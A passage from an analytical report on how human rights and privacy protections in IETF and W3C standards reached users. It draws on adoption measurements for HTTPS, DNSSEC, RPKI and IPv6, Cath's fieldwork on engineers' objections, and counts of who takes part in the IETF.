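On 26 October the TAG posted its interim view. It accepted that WebMCP addresses a real problem, because agents using ordinary pages can be slow and unreliable. It listed concerns that "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships", including the risk of a web that only agents can use, but its members had not agreed on how much each concern mattered. They planned a separate document on the security and privacy of browsing by agents. A separate document makes sense if those problems extend beyond WebMCP, but it also means that WebMCP's designers could satisfy much of the review without solving them.

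Reviewers also noticed that the WebMCP specification did not cite the machine learning principles, even though its designers' sister group had produced them. Doty, by then a chair of W3C's privacy group, had separately pointed out that the designers described some privacy and security risks without offering any way to reduce them.

TAG members considered calling their verdict "satisfied with concerns", but some recalled that an earlier group had noticed the word "satisfied" and ignored the concerns. The TAG had still not issued a final verdict by the end of October.

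### What the requirement changed

W3C's reviewers can expect specification authors to give them time, which HRPC's reviewers never could. Martini and ten Oever had to choose QUIC for review themselves, whereas WebMCP's designers went to W3C's reviewers, attended their meetings and answered them in public. An objection that failed still left the Digital Credentials group with a recommendation from the W3C Council. Neither case shows that users are safer as a result, and WebMCP's design may still change a great deal.

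The requirement had the least effect on timing. Companies were using EME, Digital Credentials and an early WebMCP before the disputes about them ended. A reviewer can delay W3C's approval, but a company with a popular browser may not need that approval to ship a feature. Reviewers are also short of time, and the rules let a group proceed if reviewers do not respond.

W3C differs from the IETF in many ways besides required review, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of that review. W3C's members pay fees, and its staff mediate disputes. Its work mostly concerns browsers, where a threat to privacy is often easier to see than in a routing protocol. Nearly everyone uses a browser built on one of three engines, so Apple or Mozilla can hinder a proposal more by refusing to implement it than a reviewer can by objecting. Mozilla removed the battery readings without needing a review. The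 same person may also review a proposal and help shape a browser engine's position on it. Marcos Cáceres, one of WebMCP's sternest critics on the TAG, had contributed to WebKit's position against it.

Required review also covers only the subjects that W3C has assigned to a group. W3C's *Horizontal Groups* lists five groups as of June 2026, for accessibility, internationalisation, privacy, security and architecture. An objection about the wider social effects of digital identity fits none of them well. *Further Aligning W3C's Program of Technical Work with Human Rights* (Appelquist and de Vries, 2026), which W3C's Advisory Board published in August 2026, proposes adding reviews of societal impact and making it easier for civil society groups to take part. Neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it. Appelquist, Doty and three others have also started a group to write human rights checklists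 and threat models, which W3C's *Threats and Harms Community Group* (2026) describes as material that could become part of wide review. Until W3C adopts such measures, its human rights reviews will be as voluntary as the IETF's.

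## Measurements of whether written protections reached users

Measurements of browsers, websites and network traffic can show whether a protection in a specification reached the people it was meant for.

### The cookie default that browser makers left out

The IETF published its first cookie standard, RFC 2109, in February 1997. It required browser makers either to refuse third-party cookies or to offer a setting for accepting them that was off by default, and the 2000 version repeated this requirement. The concern was that someone who opens a newspaper's website has no way of knowing that the browser will also contact an advertiser's server.

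Netscape and Microsoft ignored the default in both versions. Netscape did add a setting that let users refuse third-party cookies, apparently in response to the IETF's discussions, but left it switched off. Few people would have turned it on. In 2001 the analytics company WebSideStory found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views.

Browser makers could leave out the standard's default on third-party cookies without breaking anything. If a browser sends cookies in the wrong format, websites stop working and users complain, but a browser that accepts every third-party cookie works everywhere. Netscape and Microsoft also gave their browsers away while selling server software to businesses, many of which wanted targeted advertising. Advertising networks barely existed when drafting began in December 1995, but by the time RFC 2109 came out 14 months later,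 several had built their business on third-party cookies.

Browser makers still decide whether to block third-party cookies. Safari, Firefox and Brave now restrict or block them, according to HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025), an annual survey of millions of websites. About 60% of the cookies in the survey were third-party. Google, which sells advertising, decided in 2025 to keep third-party cookies in Chrome and dropped most of its Privacy Sandbox, a set of proposed replacements. Users therefore get the protection that the IETF described in 1997 only if their browser provides it.

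### How HTTPS spread

HTTPS now protects nearly all web browsing, although half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020, with little change since. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025), which used data from over 140 million Firefox users, found that about 92% of page loads were encrypted in early 2025. Most of the unencrypted loads went to devices on a local network, such as a home router's settings page, and 2.4% of all loads were unencrypted connections to other sites. HTTP Archive's *Security*, which counted websites instead of page loads, found HTTPS on 97.3% of mobile home pages in 2025.

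Counting by website and counting by traffic used to give very different results. In June 2016 only about 13% of the domains in one network's traffic used HTTPS at all, according to *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018). Twenty domains carried about 85% of the encrypted data, and Google and Facebook alone carried about 65%. Of the million most popular websites, about 116,000 used HTTPS by default in September 2016, according to a count cited in *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017). A few large sites had switched early, including YouTube in 2014 and Wikipedia in 2015. Those changes encrypted a lot of browsing but did not protect visits to other sites, such as a small clinic's.

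Small sites needed cheaper certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real example.org and not an impostor. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, has issued them free since 2015. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that the number of websites it serves grew from 492 million to 762 million during 2025. HTTP Archive found Let's Encrypt certificates on 52.6% of the sites it examined.

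It is hard to say how much of the growth in encrypted browsing Let's Encrypt caused. The encrypted share of page loads in Firefox doubled between 2016 and 2019, soon after the service opened. But Kerschbaumer and colleagues list several other changes from around that time, such as search engines beginning to rank HTTPS sites higher and browsers beginning to reserve some powerful features for them. Browsers' "Not Secure" labels and the US government's HTTPS mandate for federal websites also date from this period. Kerschbaumer and colleagues do not try to separate the causes, and Aas does not claim all the credit for Let's Encrypt.

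### Why DNSSEC, RPKI and IPv6 were slower

Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let a resolver check that the address it receives for a website is genuine. The owner of example.org signs its records and publishes a key for checking the signatures. The .org servers publish a record that authenticates this key, and the root servers do the same for the .org key. The resolver follows this chain down from the root. If the record at .org is missing, the resolver cannot verify the owner's key and so cannot use the signatures. Engineers call such a domain an "island of security", and *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) describes these islands as a significant barrier to adoption.

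The IETF published the current version of DNSSEC in 2005. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that about 268,000 (6.9%) of 3.9 million popular domains had published keys. Only about 203,000 (5.2%) had the matching record in the parent domain, so resolvers could not verify the keys of at least about 24% of the domains that had published them. The percentages are approximate because some of the study's totals are inconsistent, but they agree with the single-digit adoption that Bucknall and colleagues report. Domain owners gain little from signing until resolvers check signatures, and resolver operators gain little from checking until more owners sign.

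Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) has a similar problem. A network that makes a false routing announcement over BGP can attract traffic meant for someone else. RPKI lets the holder of a block of internet addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it. Other networks then have to check announcements against these statements and discard any that conflict.

A network that starts checking announcements before others do may get little protection. If network A discards a false announcement but its neighbour B accepts it, any traffic A sends through B still goes to the wrong place. A also risks cutting its customers off from a legitimate site when it discards an announcement that failed the check only because of a mistake in the signed statement. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) identifies both problems as obstacles to adoption.

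Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI has only recently reached 50% coverage, a figure that can easily overstate how well users are protected. If half of all address blocks had signed statements and half of all networks checked them, and the two were unrelated, a network receiving a false announcement would check it against a signed statement in only a quarter of cases. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to measure how many networks check.

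IPv6 is a well-measured example of a costly upgrade, though its main purpose is to provide more internet addresses, not to protect privacy. The IETF standardised it in 1998. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. The share was 73% in France, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, which manages internet addresses for the Asia-Pacific region, puts the worldwide figure at 42% after weighting each country by its number of internet users.

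Both of those figures count users. The network engineer Randy Bush objected that they do not represent the internet as a whole. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), he noted that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect. A single exchange does not represent the whole internet either, but a person who can use IPv6 may still use the older IPv4 for much of what they do. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) found that the IPv6 share of traffic varied widely between homes and from day to day.

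IPv4 and IPv6 devices cannot communicate directly, so an early adopter had to pay to run both or to translate between them. APNIC explains that internet providers that had already invested heavily in IPv4 tried to get the most out of it. Newer companies, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start.

HTTPS had an advantage over all three because browsers already supported it. A website that installed a certificate could protect its own visitors that day, even if no other website did the same.

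### Interference with encrypted connections

Someone who controls a network can also undermine a protection after people have started using it. Firefox's HTTPS-First feature tries an encrypted connection and falls back to unencrypted HTTP if the attempt fails. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that about 14% of the page loads it tried to upgrade fell back. Most of those websites probably did not support HTTPS. But the browser also falls back when the network blocks the encrypted connection, so an attacker could block it on purpose and then read the page.

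Websites can prevent this by telling browsers to use only HTTPS in future. In 2025, 36% of mobile pages did so, according to HTTP Archive. A browser must reach the site securely once to receive the instruction, so the first visit is left exposed. Browser makers therefore include a list of sites that always require HTTPS, but it had only about 106,000 entries in early 2025.

Since October 2026, Chrome has handled fallback to unencrypted connections more strictly by asking users for permission before it opens one to a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that the older "Not Secure" label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. In an earlier trial, Thompson and colleagues found that the median user saw less than one warning a week. Rare warnings are more likely to get people's attention, but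 users can still click through them.

Governments can block encrypted traffic without decrypting it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues (2023) on how China's national firewall detects and blocks fully encrypted traffic. Encrypting a connection's opening messages, the handshake, could provoke the same response. A browser normally sends a website's name unencrypted in the handshake, so a censor can block that site and leave others alone. If the browser hides the name, the censor must let the connection through or block every connection that looks like it. Blocking them all disrupts little of the web while few sites hide their names, but would disrupt much of it if most sites did. Early users of this protection therefore face the same difficulty as early users of RPKI, and they may lose access to a site.

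### Conditions that carried protections into use

| Standard | Published | Recent measure of use | What helped | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing third-party cookies by default | 1997 | Several browsers restrict them; Chrome does not (2025) | Some browser makers' own decisions | Advertising interests |
| IPv6 | 1998 | 42–50% of users (2026) | New networks, easy setup by cloud companies | Cost of running two versions |
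| HTTPS | 2000 | 97.3% of mobile home pages (2025) | Free certificates, browser changes, mandates | Cost and difficulty of certificates |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | About 5–7% of popular domains | Support from some parent domains | Needs owners, parents and resolvers to act |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% coverage (2026) | Growing use by networks | Needs other networks to check |

HTTPS benefited from several of these conditions at about the same time, so its overall history cannot show which mattered most, and narrower comparisons are more useful.

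There is strong evidence for protecting users by default. Firefox offers a strict mode that never uses HTTP without asking. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million people have ever switched it on, and about a third of them switched it off again. A browser maker can protect far more people by changing the default than by adding an optional setting, even if the default is less strict.

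Local networks help test whether free tooling spreads encryption, because Let's Encrypt cannot issue a certificate for an address like 192.168.0.1, which millions of home routers use and nobody owns. HTTP is still common on these networks. Thompson and colleagues found that HTTPS accounted for 84% of Chrome page loads on Linux, but nearly 97% once they excluded private sites. This fits the view that people adopt encryption where certificates are easy to get, although private sites also need it less because an attacker must already be on the same network. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* similarly found that cloud customers were more likely to use IPv6 where their provider made it easy to switch on.

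HTTPS mandates worked where they applied, but each covered only part of the web. The payment card industry required HTTPS for card transactions, and Bucknall and colleagues note that financial transactions were the main use of HTTPS for years while most of the web stayed unencrypted. The US government required HTTPS only on federal websites, so its rule probably had little direct effect on the rest of the web.

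Large implementers can act faster than a standards body. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Websites that depend on those keys have just over three months to get new certificates, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. The IETF has no comparable way to compel websites. But Google's control over Chrome also let it keep third-party cookies.

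The number of parties who must cooperate on a protection matters as much as its wording, as it did with Do Not Track. A reviewer of an early draft can ask who would have to implement the protection, whether they would benefit before others implemented it, and whether anyone would lose money.

### Adoption and people's rights

Protections reach users unevenly across the world, which worldwide averages don't show. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that HTTPS accounted for 96.8% of Firefox page loads in North America, 80.5% in Africa, 55.2% in Myanmar, and 51.2% in Sudan. Myanmar and Sudan have both been at war in recent years, and people there may have more reason than most to fear someone reading their traffic.

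An encrypted connection can also leak information in ways that these figures don't measure. Until recently, many browsers checked whether a certificate was still valid by asking the organisation that had issued it, which revealed the site the user was visiting. Let's Encrypt was answering over four billion of these requests a day at the start of 2025. It did not keep the data, but Aas points out that nobody could be sure other issuers did the same. Let's Encrypt shut the service down that August, which improved privacy but would not have changed the share of page loads using HTTPS.

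The measured use of a protection can also change when its actual use does not. HTTP Archive recorded a 20% fall in requests with forward secrecy, the protection at the centre of the TLS 1.3 dispute. This was probably because its count left out QUIC connections, which also have forward secrecy.

DNSSEC can show that an address is genuine, but it does not hide which names people look up. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) notes that DNSSEC's designers had no privacy goals. HTTPS does protect privacy, but only from people between the browser and the website. The website can still sell whatever the user sends it.

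To learn whether people's rights are better protected, researchers would have to study what happens to people. After a country's main news sites adopt HTTPS, they could examine whether police make fewer arrests based on intercepted web traffic, or whether more people read about banned subjects. A fall in arrests would still be hard to interpret, because the police might have started demanding records from the websites instead.

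## How engineers responded, from fieldwork and experiments

Engineers have to agree to put a protection in a specification before it can reach anybody. Mailing lists record what they decided, but people do not always give their real reasons publicly. The anthropologist Corinne Cath asked many engineers about their reasons in private and watched them argue.

### The people Cath studied

Cath interviewed 65 people and took part in 14 IETF meetings between 2016 and 2020, five in person and nine online. Her doctoral thesis, *Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth, 2021), draws on the same fieldwork but counts only eight online meetings. Thirty-five of the interviewees had worked directly on human rights at the IETF, and 30 came from the wider organisation. Cath began with the people who contributed most to HRPC's discussions, then asked interviewees to suggest others. She heard no new themes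 after about 50 interviews, but continued because the subject was so divisive that she might have reached only its keenest supporters and opponents. She also collected more than 500 documents and followed up to 20 mailing lists.

Three people formed HRPC: a lawyer who ran a digital rights organisation in Brazil, a technologist at a free-expression organisation in Britain, and an American engineer with long experience of the IETF. About 75 people were active in the group between 2014 and 2017. Roughly a third worked in industry, a third for human rights and civil liberties organisations, and a third in universities, with a few from government. Up to 120 people came to its meetings. Many participants also wrote standards at the IETF, so the dispute was partly among engineers.

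Cath's sample covers HRPC much better than the IETF. If all 35 interviewees who worked on human rights were among HRPC's 75 active participants, Cath spoke to nearly half the group. The other 30 interviewees make up fewer than one in 200 of the people who take part in the IETF each year. Cath can show what kinds of objections engineers raised and how they explained them, but not what share of engineers held each view.

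Cath also had a stake in the outcome. She co-wrote RFC 8280, HRPC's first guidelines, and before her doctorate she spent a year at a human rights organisation that was active in the IETF. According to the author's note to *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (Cath, 2026), a later chapter on the IETF, she is now interim director of digital at ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation whose staff helped to found HRPC. That job came years after the interviews and can't have influenced them. Her work on the RFC is a bigger concern, because she was explaining why engineers had ignored a document she helped write. An author may find it easier to blame the readers' culture than the document. But Cath criticises the advocates at length in her thesis and admits that hardly anyone outside their circle used RFC 8280. Those findings are more credible because she co-wrote it.

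### Four principles and four objections

Cath's central finding is that many engineers believe the IETF should not prescribe how people use its protocols. Her interviewees repeatedly cited four principles that they credited with the internet's success, and each gave them a reason to object to human rights work.

The first principle was connectivity, by which engineers mostly meant connections between machines. Many concluded that human rights had nothing to do with their protocols. One said that TCP either delivers the packets or doesn't. During another argument, a senior engineer shouted at an advocate that no humans were involved, and the advocate pointed at the engineer and said that he was the human. Advocates also mentioned email and video calls, which connect people. But the objection fails even for protocols that only machines use. When a resolver sends a root server a query for depression.example.org,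 no person normally reads the message, but it reveals what somebody looked up.

Permissionless innovation means anyone can connect a network or launch a service without asking a central authority. Engineers feared that considering human rights would lead to such an authority. One said the subject brought to mind the ITU, and imitated a delegate formally asking the chairwoman for permission to disagree with "the gentleman from 'Slowbovia'". HRPC did not propose requiring permission to build things. Even a compulsory human rights section would only have limited what the IETF published, as its security section already does.

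Engineers who appealed to interoperability described standards as advice. Networks that follow an RFC can communicate with each other, and a network that ignores it bears the consequences. Several of these engineers said that the IETF has no "protocol police". This is the best of the four objections because the IETF can't enforce its standards, as the fate of the cookie standard's privacy default showed. But that is a poor reason to leave a protection out of the text, since some makers will follow the standard anyway.

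Openness described both the network and the way engineers worked. Participants on HRPC's mailing list argued over whether RFC 7258, the IETF's statement against mass surveillance, was political. One engineer replied that the IETF had followed its open process, and that some people thought the document went too far and others not far enough, "so it's probably about right." A fair procedure is a good reason to accept a decision, but it represents only the people able and willing to use it. In *The Enemy is us*, slides for a 2021 talk to network operators, Cath blamed the IETF's problems partly on people mistaking open procedures for an accessible culture.

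In her 2026 chapter, Cath argues that the IETF's confrontational habits put women and non-commercial participants at a disadvantage, although no rule excludes them. In her 2020 Hackcurio essay, *What's Wrong with Loud Men Talking Loudly?*, she notes that the IETF's own guide for newcomers warned that participants could verge on rudeness. During her fieldwork, senior engineers raised their voices at advocates in meetings and disparaged their work behind their backs. If an advocate stops coming after treatment like this, the chair no longer has an objection from them to resolve.

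Belief in voluntary standards extends beyond opponents of human rights review. *The Nature of Internet Standards*, a series of essays by the IETF engineer Mark Nottingham, defends voluntary adoption as critical to the internet's health, but also treats standards bodies as a type of regulator. The United Nations human rights office similarly said in a 2023 report that standards constrain behaviour even though compliance is usually voluntary. People who buy a phone, for example, don't choose the protocols it uses.

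Engineers also prescribe a lot when they see a reason to. The QUIC specification, for example, sets how often anyone who uses the spin bit must turn it off. Avoiding prescription therefore seems to be more a default than a rule, and engineers set it aside for some problems but not others.

### How the objections changed

The arguments shifted over the six years that Cath traced. HRPC first concentrated on free expression and association, partly because one founder's employer had a US government grant for that work. Engineers objected that choosing some rights over others was a value judgement and pressed the group to consider all of them. Cath attributes the breadth of RFC 8280 partly to this pressure. The people behind the IETF's privacy guidance had instead advised taking one area at a time.

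From about 2016, engineers began to argue that human rights law binds states, and that the IETF was not even a legal entity. The second point stopped being true during Cath's fieldwork, when the IETF acquired a legal entity of its own. The first is roughly right as a description of treaties, but engineers don't need a treaty to justify fixing a security flaw, and the point has little bearing on whether they should avoid causing harm they can foresee.

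After 2018, once advocates had started to review working groups' drafts, engineers worried mainly about outside authority. One feared that if governments noticed the IETF discussing human rights, they might come and "declare the territory". The fear had some basis, since the ITU already gives governments a forum for writing telecommunications standards, and some of them would like it to have more say over the internet. It is less clear how a voluntary questionnaire would have helped those governments.

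Some engineers who called protocols apolitical in public told Cath in private that they were political. One described the claim that the IETF does not do politics as a "fig leaf". Another pointed to W3C, where a rival group called WHATWG formed and writes some of the web's standards. He thought that if the IETF became openly political, engineers who disliked this might leave and set up a rival too. Cath calls this stance "engineered innocence", meaning that engineers deliberately present themselves as blameless to protect the IETF. These private admissions are probably the study's most valuable evidence, and mailing lists could not have supplied them. They do not show that most engineers were insincere, because those who really believed that protocols were apolitical had no contrary view to admit.

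Engineers also demanded measurable proof. Cath found that advocates struggled to get engineers to consider any social value that nobody could test statistically or observe in the network. Participants dismissed her research as "anecdotal" for the same reason. The demand was partly fair, because the advocates wanted busy people to do extra work and had little evidence that it would help. But the IETF had not required such proof before making security sections compulsory, and many of the early ones were nearly empty.

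When people doubted that the guidelines were useful, HRPC's chairs invited engineers to try them on protocols they were working on. Nine engineers did, and all of them found the exercise interesting and said it showed them social effects they had not expected. But they concluded that most of the problems arose after a protocol had left the IETF, when companies deployed it, and many repeated that their protocols only connected machines. These volunteers were probably more sympathetic than the average engineer, and even they considered the effects somebody else's responsibility, so a better questionnaire alone is unlikely to change much.

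### The right to bear arms in RFC 8492

The oddest response to HRPC appeared in an RFC of February 2019. Harkins (2019), in *Secure Password Ciphersuites for Transport Layer Security (TLS)*, describes a way for two computers that share a password to set up an encrypted connection. The document has a section headed "Human Rights Considerations", which cites RFC 8280 and then argues as follows:

1. Many governments class software of this kind as armaments or munitions.
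2. The most fundamental human right is the right to protect oneself, and the right to keep and bear arms is an example of it.
3. People can therefore use the protocol as arms against attackers such as "criminals, governments, lawyers, etc."

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on which HRPC based its work, contains no right to bear arms. Cath describes Harkins's section on that right as pro-gun advocacy. Her thesis also suggests another reading, that engineers invoked rights like this one to show that human rights had no place in the IETF. This reading fits the text better, because the list of attackers includes lawyers and the argument depends on a pun about munitions. But Harkins does not say the section is a joke, so calling it satire is an interpretation.

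This RFC's header marks it as an independent submission, so Cath overstates its standing by calling it the first IETF RFC with a human rights section. The IETF's record of Harkins's 2018 draft of the same title shows that the draft replaced one carrying the TLS working group's name and went through a conflict review. Such a review checks whether publishing an independent document would interfere with the IETF's own work. It does not endorse the contents, so the human rights section is evidence of one engineer's attitude.

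A serious human rights section could have discussed how the protocol handles usernames. It can protect them from eavesdroppers, but it can also send them unprotected, as it does for a user called fred in the document's worked example. A reviewer using HRPC's questions might have asked why the unprotected option existed and who could see the name. Harkins devotes more than three pages to security and three paragraphs to human rights. Authors can fill a required section with boilerplate, and this case shows that making the section optional does not prevent mockery.

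### Turning a right into a threat

Engineers were much more willing to act when someone presented a right as protection against an attacker. Cath's interviewees all said they had known about American wiretaps before Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, but had considered the IETF's security good enough except in what one called "some crazy scenario" in which a government spent millions of dollars to break it. After Snowden showed that the scenario was real, the engineers updated their threat model, and the IETF issued RFC 7258 in 2014.

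Most of the engineers told Cath that the disclosures had not changed their view of the IETF's role. They still saw the internet as a force for good and protocols as voluntary. So they were able to protect privacy without first accepting a theory about protocols and human rights, which matters for anyone who hopes to persuade engineers.

An engineer gave a smaller example in a mailing-list post that Cath quotes. A laptop that joins a café's Wi-Fi uses the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP) to ask the network for an internet address. One specification required devices to include an identifier in the request, so a laptop that changed its hardware address to avoid tracking could still be recognized if it sent the same identifier as before. RFC 7844 later standardized a way for devices to make anonymous requests. The engineer called this a good example of code embodying a political position,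 but the change also makes sense to someone concerned only with what an eavesdropper can collect.

The approach works badly for harms that have no attacker. If a protocol sends its error messages in a character set that can't represent Thai, a Thai speaker may be unable to read them, but nobody has attacked that person. HRPC's review of QUIC asked for one change to address a possible attack, involving the spin bit, and one to address a harm without an attacker, involving the encoding of error messages. The final specification restricted the spin bit but did not require the encoding. The spin bit also had opponents inside the working group, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

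### Advocates who wrote technical text

Some advocates wrote documents that engineers could use directly. Mallory Knodel, who has co-chaired HRPC, worked on a draft that urged authors to avoid oppressive terms, such as "master" and "slave" for a controlling device and the device it controls. The mailing list discussion in 2020 was so heated, and participants broke the IETF's code of conduct so often, that the IETF's chair muted the thread. She was not sure that anyone had ever done that on the list before.

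Less than three years later, the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body, cited the same draft as a sign of progress. *IAB Response to the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) lists it among efforts to make the IETF more inclusive, and relies on another of Knodel's drafts for its definition of end-to-end encryption. The Board had an obvious reason to mention such work because it was writing to a UN human rights office. Still, it used an advocate's definition in an official reply, a kind of adoption that RFC 8280 seldom received.

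HRPC tried to earn acceptance by following procedure. It chose to follow the IETF's publication rules rather than the IRTF's looser ones, and modelled its guidelines on the IETF's privacy guidance. An advocate told Cath that playing by the book "got us nowhere". Cath argues that copying an optional privacy document made human rights look optional too. Cath probably overstates the group's options, because a research group could not make anything compulsory.

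Her other criticism is harder to answer. She thinks the advocates expected too much from changes to technology and wrongly assumed that engineers already shared their values. On the first point she nearly agrees with Mueller and Badiei, though she otherwise rejects their dismissal of the whole effort.

### Ten Oever's emphasis on commercial incentives

Niels ten Oever, RFC 8280's other author, reached a related conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *Wired Norms* (2020). It argues that the bodies governing the internet's infrastructure favour norms that help independent networks connect and resist norms that do not. Another of his studies, *This Is Not How We Imagined It*, examines how technology and commercial pressure pulled the internet away from the principles its engineers professed. If engineers tolerated those departures for business reasons but cited the same principles against human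 rights, the principles can't fully explain their opposition.

Cath's interviews offer some support for this. One engineer told her that connectivity is about money, citing QUIC, which improves connections for everyone and also benefits Google. But Cath's agreement with ten Oever is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because they wrote RFC 8280 together and her thesis thanks ten Oever as a former boss and close friend. A study by someone with no connection to HRPC would be a better check on their findings.

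### The Internet Architecture Board's reply

The Internet Architecture Board gave the engineers' view in March 2023, when the UN human rights office asked for comments on technical standards. Its reply is far friendlier to human rights than many of Cath's interviewees were. The Board says that including legal and human rights experts is important to protocol development, and it credits HRPC with raising awareness. The leaders of the Board and the IETF also accepted an invitation to speak at a day-long UN session in Geneva, according to the IETF's *UN report calls for new era for digital governance*, though discussing human rights with the UN was roughly what some engineers had feared a few years earlier.

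On the main question, however, the Board agrees with the engineers. It says the gap between writing a standard and deploying it is intentional. Engineers design building blocks, and nobody can foresee everything that people will build with them. A standards body can help by "offering only options that support human rights", but the Board thinks that controlling what happens next is difficult and not the body's purpose. It adds that restricting how people use the internet can itself harm their rights. For example, a protocol that made propaganda harder to send might also make it harder to send the reporting that exposes it.

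This position is more careful than denying that protocols affect people. Engineers who hold it also concede a good deal, because a values review tries to influence the choice of which options to offer. That choice mattered a great deal to the banks that wanted to monitor TLS 1.3 traffic.

The reply is less reliable about the IETF's own rules. It cites RFC 6973 to say that all IETF work must discuss both security and privacy. But RFC 6973 does not require this, and only the security section is mandatory. A UN official who believed the reply would think privacy review was much better established than it was.

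The Board also thought voluntary AI standards were unlikely unless products had to work together, because a company can build a machine learning system without coordinating with anyone else. It expected regulation to be the more common motive, which would make AI standards less than voluntary. The EU's harmonised standards fit this prediction. MCP, which Anthropic released 20 months later, fits the exception, because agents and tools from different companies need a common way to connect. Engineers working on MCP could therefore raise the IETF's objection in almost the same words. The objection would make much less sense in a committee whose standard gives companies a legal presumption of compliance, because such a standard is meant to prescribe what companies do.

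### Experiments with ethical prompts

Unlike fieldwork, an experiment can show what engineers would have decided if nobody had raised human rights, because researchers give a prompt to some participants and not to others.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, while a control group answered without it. The instruction had no observable effect on the answers.

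The study was large enough to detect a big effect but could have missed a modest one. If two groups of 84 people each split about evenly on a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 15 percentage points. An improvement in the decisions of one developer in ten could easily go unnoticed, although it would be enough to make a one-page code worthwhile.

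A general code also gives less guidance than a good review question, because a developer told to avoid harm must still work out what might cause it. RFC 9620 includes a question about whether an identifier is persistent, which an engineer can check in the draft. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a statement of values at the front of a standard than against a detailed questionnaire.

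Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann tested a more structured method in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022). They asked participants to examine technology products through three ethical theories. Participants used utilitarianism to consider a product's good and bad consequences, virtue ethics to consider its effects on people's character, and duty-based ethics to consider the principles they thought important. They identified a wide range of values, and the theories complemented one another. Spiekermann helped write IEEE 7000, an engineering standard that uses a similar method, so she too had a stake in the result.

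McNamara and colleagues measured decisions, while Bednar and Spiekermann measured what people noticed. A prompt may help people notice more without affecting their decisions. HRPC's nine trial reviews followed that pattern, since the engineers saw new social effects but left them for others to deal with.

Neither study reproduced the conditions of a standards committee. Participants lose nothing by choosing the ethical answer in a scenario, but an engineer who does so in a working group may delay a product their employer has already announced. The engineer also has to persuade people from rival companies, sometimes over several years, and a chair decides whether the group has answered the objection. Neither experiment included anyone like the IETF's security specialists, who can hold a document back. A closer test would give several teams the same draft with the same hidden privacy flaw,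 assign some of them a reviewer who could block the draft, and compare the resulting specifications.

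## Who was able to take part, from surveys and counts

Reviewers can't influence a draft unless they are there when engineers discuss it. The IETF lets anyone join, but far fewer people have the time and money to keep taking part. Counts of participants often lump together being allowed to join, attending, writing the text, and deciding what goes into it.

At the IETF, fewer people reach each higher level. The IETF counted 8,590 people who posted to a mailing list, registered for a meeting or wrote an Internet-Draft in 2025. Area directors, who oversee the working groups and sit on the IESG, make up less than 1% of active participants, according to *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023).

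| Level | Measure at the IETF | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed in | Addresses subscribed to mailing lists | About 50,000 |
| Attending | Meeting registrations in 2025 | 4,662 |
| Attending | People who posted to a list in 2025 | 4,457 |
| Writing | Authors of Internet-Drafts in 2025 | 3,112 |
| Deciding | Area directors | Under 1% of active participants |

These numbers overstate participation in some ways. Someone who went to all three meetings in 2025 registered three times, so a typical meeting had about 1,550 people. *IETF 125 post-meeting survey* (Gohil and Mustafa, 2026) gives a similar figure of 1,515 for Shenzhen in March 2026. Writing a draft is also easier than getting a working group to accept it. Working groups adopt about 20% of drafts, and about 75% of those become RFCs, so only around 15% of all drafts are both adopted and published as RFCs.

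### What the IETF's survey found

In December 2025 the IETF sent its latest community survey to all of the roughly 50,000 addresses subscribed to its mailing lists, and it published the results in July 2026 (IETF, 2026). Its summary reports over 1,700 responses in one place and 1,480 in another, a response rate of about 3% either way. Keen participants are probably more likely to answer than people who only read the lists.

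Attendance records are a useful check on the survey. *Global Standards, Local Voices*, by Silva, Silva and colleagues, compiles attendee lists for nearly every meeting from the first to the 123rd, in July 2025. Where a list did not give someone's country, the researchers inferred it from telephone codes, email addresses or the person's other meetings.

| Region | Survey respondents, 2025 | Attendance at all meetings to July 2025 |
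|---|---|---|
| North America | 35.9% | 49.2% |
| Europe | 40.6% | 20.8% |
| Asia | 11.2% | 16.7% |
| Africa | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Latin America | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Oceania | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Middle East | 1.3% | Not listed separately |
| Unknown or no answer | 2.0% | 10.2% |

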